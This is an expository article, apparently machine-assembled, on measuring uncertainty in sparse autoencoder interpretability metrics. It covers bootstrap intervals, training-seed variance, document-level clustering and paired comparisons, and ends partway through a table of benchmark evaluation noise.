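# Uncertainty in interpretability metrics when only one training run is feasible

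## What is measured, what is resampled and what a training run adds

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A common tool for studying language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network. Researchers train it to break the language model's internal numbers into parts a person might be able to understand. They then score it on how faithfully it reproduces the model's internal state, or on how closely it resembles another SAE.

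Both networks come from training procedures that use random numbers. Running the same procedure again with different random numbers yields a somewhat different network and a somewhat different score. The obvious way to measure these differences is to train several times, but many research groups lack the resources. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Most groups instead score the one network they have on a lot of text and compute an error bar from the variation across that text. This error bar is valid for that variation, but people read it as covering more.

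### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents each token by a long list of numbers, the activation vector x. An SAE rewrites x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic form as two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

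x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder is the equation for h. It takes many weighted sums of the entries of x, adds a constant to each, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The result is the sparse code h, which is much longer than x and has nearly all its entries equal to zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, and a latent fires on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder is the equation for x̂. Each latent has one column of the matrix W_D, which is a direction in the space of activations, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the columns of the latents that fired, each scaled by its entry in h, plus a fixed offset. A feature is a property of the model's own representation, which a latent may or may not capture.

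Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The term ‖h‖₁, the sum of the entries of h, penalizes firing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. A widely used SAE for the open model Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues put the usual number that fire on a token between 20 and 200.

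The loss contains no term for what a latent means, and it doesn't determine a unique dictionary, since quite different sets of columns can reach nearly the same loss. Which set training produces depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. The result therefore depends on the seed, the number that fixes those random choices, just as it depends on the architecture.

### Reconstruction scores and similarity scores

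A reconstruction score compares x with x̂ over a body of text. The simplest is the mean squared error. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations, so a perfect SAE scores 1 and one that always returns the average activation scores 0. Another score, "loss recovered", measures how much the errors affect the model's next-token predictions. It is (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H* is the model's next-token loss when x̂ replaces x, H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace x. A value of 1 means that replacing x with x̂ left the loss unchanged.

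Similarity scores compare two trained objects instead of measuring one. For dictionaries, the usual method computes the cosine between every direction in one and every direction in the other, pairs the directions one to one to maximize the total cosine, and averages the cosines of the pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses such a score to compare SAEs with an artificial model whose true directions are known. Other studies compare two SAEs that differ only in their seed.

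A reconstruction score depends on the text used to measure it, so using more text estimates it more precisely. The similarity of two dictionaries is computed without any text, so it is a fixed number once both dictionaries exist. Someone with a single run can't compute the similarity between seeds.

### The bootstrap

The standard way to put an interval around a score without assuming a formula for its distribution is the nonparametric bootstrap. The version here follows Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*:

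1. Start from the n units behind the score, say n documents.
2. Draw n units from them at random with replacement, so that some documents turn up twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recompute the statistic on this draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Sort the B results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95 percent interval.

In Hesterberg's example, a student timed television commercials. Ten half-hours of basic cable averaged 9.21 minutes of advertising, and the middle 95 percent of 10,000 resampled averages ran from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes. Resampling uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. We can't keep collecting new half-hours, so we draw repeatedly from the ten we have and measure how much the average varies.

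Hesterberg suggests 1,000 resamples for rough work and 10,000 or more where accuracy matters. Increasing the number of resamples, B, only makes the ends of the interval more stable. It adds no data, and the interval stays centred on the score from the original sample.

The method assumes that the units are independent and that they are drawn from the population of interest, and either assumption can fail. Units that come in clusters are not independent. *Neyshekar* (2026), which describes a corpus of recorded Persian speech, has a test set with only 30 speakers and reports wider intervals when the resampling unit is the speaker instead of the single recording. Tokens are similarly clustered within documents, which is why careful SAE studies resample whole documents. The second assumption gets less attention. Documents are drawn from a population of documents, not from the population of SAEs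 that the recipe might have produced.

### Where the variation comes from

Chance enters an interpretability score at five points. In the order of the work they are:

1. the training of the model under study,
2. the SAE's training seed,
3. the training data and their order,
4. the evaluation sample,
5. the scoring procedure.

The 25 BERT models show that one metric can vary widely between training runs even when another is stable. Sellam and colleagues built a system on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy varied little (62.6 percent, give or take 1.2). A measure of gender bias in the same systems, a correlation with real occupational statistics, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the model's seed, although part of that variation came from training the added system.

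Even when the model is fixed, an SAE's latents depend on its training seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate for each latent the chance that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. They find that stable latents carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and unstable ones add little. This suggests that reconstruction scores should agree fairly well across seeds even when the lists of latents do not.

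The broadest measurements of variation from data and data order come from ordinary machine learning. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Redrawing the dataset changed the scores most. The starting weights generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) covers models that researchers deliberately gave a known quirk to test whether interpretability tools would find it. Three different orderings of the training data changed the tools' scores very little in nearly all cases, and far less than a change of training method did.

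The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from the evaluation sample, which isn't minor. When Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the dataset, the test examples changed along with the training examples. On their three classification tasks, a simple formula for the effect of limited test set size reproduced most of the spread. So some of what looks like training variance in such studies comes from having too few test examples.

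Scoring adds its own variation, which is easy to overlook because scoring feels like mere measurement. Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times with different evaluation seeds, and the standard deviation ranged from about 0.2 percent of the mean on some benchmarks to 23 percent on another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) documents the same problem for an AI agent that examines a model and writes down the rule the model follows. The agent can return different rules, with different accuracies, for the same model. To address this, the paper runs each trial five times, discards the best and worst runs, and averages the rest. It helps to name the two kinds of seed separately, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does, with a training seed for each SAE and separate sampling seeds for every random draw in a measurement.

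### The variance law

Bouthillier and colleagues warn that these contributions are not independent, so measuring them separately and adding them up does not give the total. The total is exactly the sum of two broader parts, one covering everything that a new training run would redraw and the other covering everything that a new evaluation of the same run would redraw.

Suppose the score is an average over n independent documents. Let τ² be the variance, across runs, of the score that each run would get on unlimited text, and let σ² be the variance of the per-document scores within a run, averaged over runs. Then

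total variance = τ² + σ²/n

Only the evaluation term has n under it. (Scoring noise that hits all documents at once, such as a random choice of which latents to test, doesn't shrink with n either, but rescoring the same SAE with new seeds will at least reveal it.)

In this invented example, the between-run standard deviation τ is 0.01 and the per-document standard deviation σ is 0.1. Assuming normal distributions, the half-width of a 95 percent interval is 1.96 standard deviations. The "new run" column gives the range around the recipe's average that will contain a newly trained SAE's score on n new documents 95 percent of the time.

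| Documents | Bootstrap half-width | Half-width for a new run | Chance that the bootstrap interval contains the recipe's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0196 | 0.028 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.0062 | 0.021 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.00196 | 0.0197 | 15% |

A hundred times as much text makes the bootstrap interval ten times narrower, but it reduces the half-width for a new run by less than a third, and no amount of text can bring that half-width below 0.0196. As the last column shows, adding text also makes the bootstrap interval less reliable as a statement about the recipe, because the interval narrows around a value specific to one run.

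Someone who repeats the study with a new seed should expect an even larger gap, since both runs deviate from the average. At 10,000 documents, the two scores can easily differ by 0.028, about fourteen times the published half-width. Money spent on more training runs reduces this uncertainty more than money spent on more documents. Five runs with 100 fresh documents each would estimate the recipe's average to within about 0.012, using a twentieth of the text.

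Bouthillier and colleagues derive the same law for the average of k scores that share a fixed ingredient, in their case a single search for good training settings. If V is the variance of one score and ρ is the correlation between scores that the shared ingredient creates, the average has variance V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k. The second term approaches ρV rather than zero as k grows. In the invented case, the shared ingredient is the training run and ρ is only about 0.01, which is too small to notice in a scatter plot but enough to produce the whole floor.

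The between-run standard deviation, τ, is not necessarily large. Had it been 0.001, the half-width for a new run at 10,000 documents would be 0.0028, compared with a bootstrap half-width of 0.0020, and omitting it would hardly matter. Its size has to be estimated from experiments, and it can be the largest source of uncertainty. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), a physics study, draws a million samples from each trained model and takes its error bar from the spread across independent training runs. Drawing more samples leaves that error bar effectively unchanged.

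### Why one run cannot supply the missing term

The estimated variance between R runs is the sum of squared deviations from their average, divided by R − 1, the degrees of freedom. With one run, the sum and the divisor are both zero, so the estimate is undefined.

The evaluation data from one run cannot show how much scores vary between runs, however the data are analysed. The score of document i can be written as μ + a + eᵢ, where μ is the recipe's average, a is the offset specific to this run and eᵢ is the deviation specific to the document. Every document has the same a, so a shifts every bootstrap average equally and adds nothing to their spread. A recipe average of 0.80 with an offset of zero produces exactly the same data as a recipe average of 0.78 with an offset of 0.02, so no resampling scheme can distinguish them. Information about τ, the spread of a across runs, has to come from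 other runs or from an assumption that this recipe behaves like others whose spread has been measured.

Bootstrapping over runs also fails when there is only one run, because every resample is that same run and the interval has zero width. Hesterberg shows that bootstrap standard errors for an average are too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is about 0.95 for his ten half-hours of television, 0.71 for two units and zero for one. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a test of how vision-language models choose experiments, reports some zero-width intervals for a different reason, which is that every sampled case gave the same answer. It describes them as "a degenerate empirical bootstrap result, not certainty".

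Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* points out that if an experimenter takes two blood samples from each rat, the sample size is still the number of rats. Counting each blood sample as a separate rat inflates the apparent evidence, an error that *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* describes as confusing pseudoreplication with genuine replication. Similarly, for a question about a training recipe, the sample size is the number of training runs, so measuring one run on ten thousand documents still gives a sample size of one.

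### Artifact claims and procedure claims

Sometimes the question is about one particular trained model. Sellam and colleagues call this model the artifact and distinguish it from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data, initialization method and loss. "This SAE explains 80 percent of the variance on web text" is a claim about an artifact. "SAEs trained this way explain 80 percent" and "method A gives better SAEs than method B" are claims about procedures.

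Claims about a single trained artifact are legitimate. An engineer who downloads a published SAE will use only that SAE, so she doesn't need to know what another seed would have produced. For her question, documents are genuine replicates, and the bootstrap interval over documents is the right one to report. The mistake usually occurs when a paper scores one SAE of each type and then draws conclusions about the types.

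*Neyshekar* describes its intervals as "conditional on the trained systems; training seeds are not resampled". It reports the spread across three training seeds separately and warns that three seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread. Sellam and colleagues resample seeds and test examples together, but their method requires several training runs.

SAE studies involve two training procedures, one for the language model and one for the SAE trained on its activations. A study that trains ten SAEs from ten seeds on the activations of one language model can support a procedure claim about the SAE recipe as applied to that model, but it still has a sample of only one language model.

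## Reconstruction scores of one sparse autoencoder

The most common artifact claim about an SAE is that it reproduces the language model's activations to within some error. Researchers usually measure that error in one of four ways. The interval around the result depends on which measure they choose and on what they treat as an independent observation.

### Four measures of the same reconstruction

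Write xₜ for the activation vector at token t, x̂ₜ for its reconstruction and N for the number of tokens. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

It has the units of a squared activation, so a layer whose activations are ten times as long shows a hundred times the error for an equally good SAE. Explained variance removes the units by dividing by the total variance of the activations:

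EV = 1 − Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² / Σ ‖xₜ − x̄‖²

Papers differ in which data they use to compute the average x̄. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) uses the training data and keeps the same denominator for every SAE it compares. Computing the average from the evaluation text instead slightly reduces the denominator and therefore the score.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between xₜ and x̂ₜ, averaged over tokens. It ignores length, so a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be scores 1, even though its squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. This matters because the penalty on h in the standard loss pushes SAEs towards reconstructions that are too short.

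For the fourth measure, researchers splice the reconstruction into the language model, replacing xₜ with x̂ₜ at every token, and record how much the next-token loss rises:

ΔL = (1/N) Σ (loss at t with x̂ − loss at t with x)

Loss recovered measures the same rise relative to the rise caused by replacing the activations with zeros, which can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the original loss is 2.5, the spliced loss is 2.6, and replacing the activations with zeros gives 10. Then loss recovered is 7.4/7.5, or 98.7 percent, but zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction would score well. The rise of 0.1 is easier to judge by comparing it with the differences in loss between real language models.

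### Explained variance is a ratio of sums

Mean squared error, cosine similarity and the rise in loss are averages over tokens, but explained variance is one minus a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the sampled text. For document d, let E_d be the sum of squared errors over its tokens and V_d the sum of squared deviations from the mean activation x̄. Then EV = 1 − ΣE_d / ΣV_d.

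A bootstrap therefore has to keep each document's two numbers together. The researcher runs the SAE once and stores the numbers in two columns, with one row per document. For each resample, the researcher draws rows with replacement and recomputes the ratio of the column totals. Ten thousand resamples take seconds.

The two columns are correlated, since a document with long and varied activations tends to have both more variance to explain and more reconstruction error. Resampling them separately removes this correlation and makes the interval too wide. In an invented example, an SAE scored on 200 documents has an explained variance of 0.80. The standard deviation across documents is 30 percent of the mean for the error E_d and 25 percent for the variance V_d, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Resampling the pairs gives a standard error of 0.0019, compared with 0.0055 when the columns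 are resampled independently and 0.0042 when only the errors are resampled and the denominator is held fixed.

A formula provides a check on the bootstrap. The delta method approximates a ratio by a straight line near its estimated value, and the variance of a straight-line expression is easy to write down. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, derive it for the ratios that Microsoft computes in its online experiments. Let r = ΣE_d / ΣV_d, and for each document compute the residual u_d = E_d − rV_d, the error it shows beyond what its variance would predict. For n documents,

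SE(EV) ≈ (standard deviation of u_d) / (√n × average of V_d)

Deng and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated ratios. Nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93 to 94 percent of the time with 20 observations, and about 95 percent of the time with 200 or more. If the formula and the bootstrap give very different intervals on a few hundred documents, the likely causes are a bug in the resampling or a handful of documents with very large activations that dominate both sums.

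Summing before dividing also affects the score. Suppose one document has error 10 and variance 100, and another has error 9 and variance 10. Their separate explained variances are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5, but the pooled score is 1 − 19/110, or 0.83. Both are legitimate, but the average measures how well the SAE does on a typical document, while the pooled score measures how much of all the variance it captures. Deng and colleagues show how much the two can differ. In their simulated data, the average over all observations was 0.667, while a standard statistical model that gives every group equal weight returned 0.547. An interval has to be computed for the version of the score that the paper reports.

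### Documents, not tokens

Reconstruction scores for tokens in the same document tend to be correlated, because the tokens share a subject, a language and a format. An SAE trained mostly on English prose, for example, may do poorly on every line of a Turkish web page or a configuration file. The model adds to the correlation because it computes the activation at each token partly from the tokens before it. For the spliced loss, a poor reconstruction early in a document can also worsen predictions throughout the rest. SAE evaluations routinely use hundreds of thousands of tokens, so treating each token as an independent observation produces very small error bars that understate the uncertainty.

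The cost of this dependence has a simple expression when all documents have the same length. Let n be the number of documents, m the number of tokens in each, s² the variance of the per-token score, and ρ the intra-document correlation, which is the share of s² that comes from differences between documents. The variance of the average score is

s²/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance if tokens were independent. The bracket is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies that variance. If ρ is 0, the bracket is 1 and each token counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, all tokens in a document carry the same information, so the variance is s²/n, as if each document had only one token.

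If an evaluation uses 200 documents of 500 tokens each, with a per-token standard deviation of 0.3 and ρ = 0.02, treating the 100,000 tokens as independent gives a 95 percent half-width of 0.0019. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, so the correct half-width is √10.98 ≈ 3.3 times larger, or 0.0062. The evaluation is as precise as one with roughly 9,100 independent tokens.

A correlation of 0.02 looks negligible, and the harm comes from the 499 that multiplies it. This also determines which extra text is worth scoring:

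| Documents | Tokens per document | Total tokens | Design effect | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 10.98 | 0.0062 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.98 | 0.0059 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 1.98 | 0.0026 |

Ten times as many tokens from the same number of documents barely help, while spreading the original 100,000 tokens over ten times as many documents more than halves the interval. (Short excerpts do change what the score measures, since the model has less context to work with.)

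Measurements on ordinary language-model tests show inflation of about this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for grouped questions. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, 1.88 times on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and 1.10 times on a third test with only a few questions per passage. For DROP, the correlation between questions on the same passage must be somewhere near 0.5. The SAE example reaches the same inflation with a twenty-fifth of the correlation because its clusters are much larger.

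Others have also found that standard errors come out too small. In simulations by Deng and colleagues with 1,000 groups of unequal size, the naive standard error averaged 0.0052, while the true value was 0.0090. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. It resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

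Because real documents differ in length, the design-effect formula is only approximate. Even a plain average over tokens becomes a ratio, the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the document lengths, so the delta method from the previous section applies again. Economists and other social scientists instead use the cluster-robust standard error, which Miller recommends. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021) proves that the two methods have the same mathematical form for experiments on groups. The document bootstrap handles unequal lengths without a formula, provided each resampled document includes all its tokens.

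Many data pipelines can undo this precaution because they pack text into sequences of fixed length, so one sequence may hold the end of one document and the start of another. Bistras and Johnson evaluate on 625 packed sequences of 400 tokens each, 250,000 tokens in total, and resample sequences. If packing splits a long document over several sequences, those sequences are not fully independent either, so it is safer to keep a document identifier for each token.

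### Two SAEs on the same documents

Researchers usually report reconstruction scores to show whether one SAE reconstructs better than another. Checking whether the two scores' intervals overlap is a poor way to find out, because the same documents can affect both scores. For example, a document full of unusual symbols is likely to be hard for both SAEs, so it changes both scores a lot but may barely change the difference between them.

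The paired bootstrap draws one set of documents, computes both scores on that set, stores the difference and repeats. For explained variance the bookkeeping is simple, because V_d depends only on the language model and is the same for both SAEs. The difference in explained variance is the sum of the document-level differences in squared error, divided by ΣV_d. Miller gives the corresponding formula, where c is the correlation between the two scores across documents:

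SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c × SE_A × SE_B)

When the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − c). At a correlation of c = 0.95, this makes it 4.5 times smaller. In the example above, each SAE's score has a half-width of 0.0062, and the difference has a half-width of 0.0087 unpaired and 0.0019 paired. A gap of 0.004 between the scores is therefore well within the unpaired half-width but about twice the paired one. Requiring that the two separate intervals not overlap would raise the necessary gap to more than 0.012.

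The correlation of 0.95 is assumed, but anyone who has kept the per-document scores can compute the actual value. Readers cannot do this when a paper publishes only totals. Software for paired and clustered comparisons of language-model test results is already available in the Python library *evalci* (2026), and by its own description every routine in it is decades old.

Pairing removes only the variation that the two SAEs share. Each SAE's score also has an offset from its own training run, which no choice of documents can remove. Because the two offsets are independent, they add twice the between-run variance of a single score to the variance of the difference, assuming the two recipes are equally variable. A paired interval therefore gives the most precise available comparison of how well two trained SAEs reconstruct this kind of text, but that precision also makes it the easiest interval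 to mistake for a comparison of their recipes.

### Choosing an interval when documents are few

The percentile interval (the middle 95 percent of the bootstrap results) works well with hundreds of documents. With ten or twenty it is too narrow, for two reasons. The bootstrap standard error is a little too small in small samples, as the television example showed. The percentile method also makes no allowance for the uncertainty in that standard error. The classical t interval corrects both by using the usual n − 1 formula and a multiplier above 1.96 that depends on n. For an average with a roughly normal distribution, the shortfall is easy to compute:

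| Documents | t multiplier | Width of percentile interval relative to t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26 | 82% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 91% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 97% |
| 200 | 1.97 | 99% |

The t interval is also flawed because it extends equally far above and below the score, while reconstruction errors tend to be skewed, with ordinary errors on many documents and very large errors on a few. A small sample may miss those few, and then it understates both the average error and the spread. A good interval for explained variance should therefore extend further below the score than above it.

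Hesterberg finds that the percentile interval is asymmetric in the right direction but has only about a third of the asymmetry it needs, and that the t interval has none. His data include 1,664 telephone repair times with a long right tail. A 95 percent interval should fall entirely below the true average 2.5 percent of the time, but the t interval does so 3.5 percent of the time and the percentile interval about 3.2 percent. For an exponential distribution, which he calls moderately skewed, he says t intervals need a sample of at least 5,000 to bring the miss rate on each side within a tenth of the intended 2.5 percent.

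Bradley Efron's BCa interval of 1987 (the letters stand for "bias-corrected and accelerated") keeps the bootstrap results and changes which percentiles to read off. It uses two numbers. The bias correction z₀ measures how far the original score lies from the median of the bootstrap scores, in standard normal units. The acceleration a measures skewness, and researchers usually estimate it by leaving out one document at a time. For a nominal percentile with normal quantile z, such as −1.96, BCa reads off the percentile with normal quantile

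z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))

If z₀ and a are both zero, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. With z₀ = 0.05 and a = 0.03, it runs from the 3.9th to the 98.6th.

As the sample grows, the coverage error of a BCa interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the errors of percentile and t intervals shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. In theory this makes BCa more accurate in large samples, but Hesterberg warns that an interval with the slower rate can do better in small ones if it gets minor corrections right, and BCa does not correct for the narrowness shown in the table above. A t interval on the document-level residuals is therefore the more cautious choice with 15 documents and mild skew, while BCa is preferable with 100 documents and obvious skew.

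Tail statistics need even more data. Deng and colleagues bootstrapped the 95th percentile of simulated clustered data, which is much harder to estimate than an average. With 100 clusters, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time for normal data and 86 percent for heavy-tailed data. With 1,000 clusters, coverage rose to 95 and 94 percent. An SAE's error on its worst 5 percent of tokens is also a tail statistic, so estimating it takes more data than estimating average error.

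When a language-model SAE's scores come from only a few documents, the best remedy is usually to score more documents, which takes little compute once the SAE is trained. The choice of interval matters most where text or labels are scarce.

### Two protein studies and their resampling units

Biology is one field where labels are scarce, and two studies from 2026 show how the right resampling unit depends on the claim. Both examine SAEs trained on the internal states of models that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Each position in the chain, called a residue, is analogous to a token, and each protein to a document.

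Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examine SAEs on the open model Boltz-1. They want to know which latents correspond to recognisable biology and whether a cheap screen can find those latents before an expensive language-model judge looks at them. The screen is stability: the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its matched partners in two SAEs trained from other seeds. Their intervals use four different units:

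| Quantity | Estimate and 95% interval | What the bootstrap resamples |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often one latent fires at a catalytic site than at other residues of the same type | 114-fold (68 to 178) | Proteins |
| Reduction in judge requests per interpretable latent found, after screening | 4.4-fold (2.2 to 8.5) | Latents |
| Increase in the share of latents that match known biology, after screening, over 21 layers | 1.97-fold (1.72 to 2.24) | Whole layers |
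| Correlation between stability and how well a latent detects a known property | 0.51 (0.39 to 0.59) | Properties, each with all its layers |

The first row concerns whether the latent would behave the same way on other proteins, and residues within a protein are not independent. The second row concerns a screen that someone would apply to other latents, so the 141 latents in the test panel are the sample. The correlation in the last row is computed from 735 latents, the best detector of each of 35 properties in each of 21 layers. Because the same 35 properties are measured in every layer, an interval that treated all 735 latents as independent would be too narrow.

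None of the four bootstraps resamples training seeds, so they can't show whether a retrained SAE would learn the same latents, however many proteins the corpus holds. Jedryszek and Crook have three SAE seeds, but they interpret only the latents of seed 1 and use seeds 2 and 3 to look for counterparts. The catalytic-site latent's interval lies far above 1, so its association with biology is hard to doubt. Yet it and four latents for zinc-binding sites have stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41, so neither of the other two SAEs contains a close match. Someone who retrained the SAE might not find these latents again, although two comparison seeds are weak evidence.

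Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, study ESMFold, another structure predictor, with SAEs at five depths. When they measure how well a latent detects an annotated site, they resample whole proteins 1,000 times. For a causal test, they switch off one latent and measure the change in a later latent that it appears to drive. They divide the average change by the average change from a matched control, which gives a ratio of 1.42 with an interval from 1.38 to 1.47. For this interval, they resample the affected latents 2,000 times and recompute both averages on each draw, which is the correct treatment of a ratio. The test covers 1,063 combinations of a connection and a protein. If several affected latents come from the same protein, their results may be correlated, which would make this interval somewhat too narrow.

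For one comparison, Liu and colleagues report a permutation band instead of an interval. They test whether adding the SAE's latents to an existing set of inputs helps predict a property such as which residues touch. They measure this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Even useless inputs can change AUROC, so they repeat the test with the latents shuffled across examples, which preserves the latents' values but breaks their link to the residues. The shuffled latents change AUROC by at most 0.010, while the real latents raise it by 0.318 for residue contact and by 0.014 for metal binding. The band is a null baseline. It rules out the possibility that the gain of 0.318 comes merely from adding more inputs, but it doesn't measure how precise that gain is. For metal binding, where the gain is just outside the band, an interval over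 proteins would have been more useful.

The same paper reports reconstruction scores without intervals. With 16 latents active per residue, explained variance at the five depths is 0.87, 0.90, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.89. Liu and colleagues describe one SAE for each setting and mention no second training seed, so a reader cannot tell whether a gap of 0.01 between depths reflects the model, the evaluation proteins or the training run. Allowing 128 active latents instead of 16 raises the score at the first depth from 0.872 to 0.988, which is too large a change to plausibly come from the choice of evaluation proteins or seed.

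### How far the training seed moves the score

Bistras and Johnson provide direct evidence on that last possibility, because they publish the explained variance of every seed. They study a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token to 8 of 128 small expert networks. Their SAE has a separate set of latents for each expert and opens only the sets that belong to the experts the router has chosen. They compare it with three alternatives that ignore or scramble the experts' identities, and they train each design from three seeds on ten million tokens. All runs face the same evaluation text, so differences between seeds within a row come from training:

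| Design | Seed scores, in ascending order |
|---|---|
| Latents assigned by expert | 0.518, 0.518, 0.519 |
| Control with the same number of parameters | 0.478, 0.481, 0.483 |
| Control with the same number of candidate latents per token | 0.457, 0.458, 0.458 |
| Control with scrambled expert identities | 0.387, 0.387, 0.388 |

Bistras and Johnson also trained versions that predict each expert's output from its input, and they scored every design at three points in training. The three seeds' scores differ by at most 0.005 in each of the resulting 24 combinations. The reported advantage over the best control is 0.038, and the worst seed of the new design beats the best seed of that control by 0.035.

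Bistras and Johnson report an interval of 0.035 to 0.040 for the advantage, using a paired hierarchical bootstrap that resamples seeds and then sequences. They caution that with three seeds the intervals "chiefly reflect variation across sequences". A rougher calculation, which ignores the sequences and applies a t interval for two groups of three scores, gives 0.038 plus or minus about 0.006. This interval is more than twice as wide as the published one, which supports their caution, but it is still far from zero, so the conclusion holds.

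The between-seed standard deviation is about 0.0025 for the control with matching parameters and about 0.0006 for the new design, although rounding to three decimals makes the second figure imprecise. Putting the larger value into the variance law from the previous section shows that the seed matters more as the evaluation grows. With the invented 200 documents, the document bootstrap covers most of the uncertainty, since allowing for a new training run widens the half-width only from 0.0062 to 0.0079. With 10,000 documents it covers very little, because the document half-width falls to 0.0009 while the half-width for a new run is still 0.0050.

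Paired comparisons are more exposed to variation between seeds. Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs by the same recipe from different seeds, scores both on those 200 documents and computes the paired interval, which has a half-width of 0.0019. The interval will exclude zero about 60 percent of the time if the between-seed standard deviation is 0.0025, and about 13 percent of the time if it is 0.0006. Such a result would be correct about those two SAEs. If one SAE had instead been trained by an old method and the other by a new one, the same result would look like evidence for the new method.

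These seed spreads come from one layer of one model after only 611 training updates, and three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Under normal assumptions, an estimate of 0.0025 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.0013 to 0.016. At the upper end, variation between seeds would far exceed the document noise, even in the small evaluation. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks also separates seed variance from scoring noise for reconstruction metrics. For now, a gap of 0.03 or more between two SAEs, each trained once, probably comes from their recipes if those resemble the ones Bistras and Johnson trained, but a gap of 0.003 could easily come from the seeds.

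Similar explained variance is also weak evidence that the SAEs have learned similar dictionaries, because reconstruction can level off during training while the dictionary is still changing.

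## Benchmark scores: how large a difference must be to count

An SAE can reproduce activations accurately even when people can't interpret its latents. Researchers therefore test the latents on benchmark tasks, such as recognising a topic or changing a fact. New SAE designs often differ from older ones in a single setting, and their inventors argue for them with small gains on SAEBench, a benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues. Chanin measured two possible sources of a small gain: evaluation noise, where the same SAE gets a different score when it is evaluated again, and training-seed variance, where the same training setup produces a different SAE when the seed changes.

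### Scoring one SAE five times

The audit covers six benchmarks:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from only the k most informative latents. It uses five datasets.
- The sae-probes benchmark runs the same kind of test on 113 datasets and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on text in which two attributes always coincide, for example texts where every doctor is male. It then switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.
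- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as one profession, and measures how much more this hurts that classifier than the classifiers for other classes.
- The explanation score, or autointerp, has one language model describe what makes a latent fire and a second model predict from the description which new texts will activate it.
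- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, while leaving its other attributes alone.

All six benchmarks involve random choices, such as which latents to explain or how to split a classifier's training data. Chanin ran each benchmark with five evaluation seeds on a published SAE with about 65,000 latents from Google's Gemma Scope collection. In the table, s is the standard deviation of the five scores, which measures the evaluation noise.

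| Score | s as a share of the mean | s | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Explanation score | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
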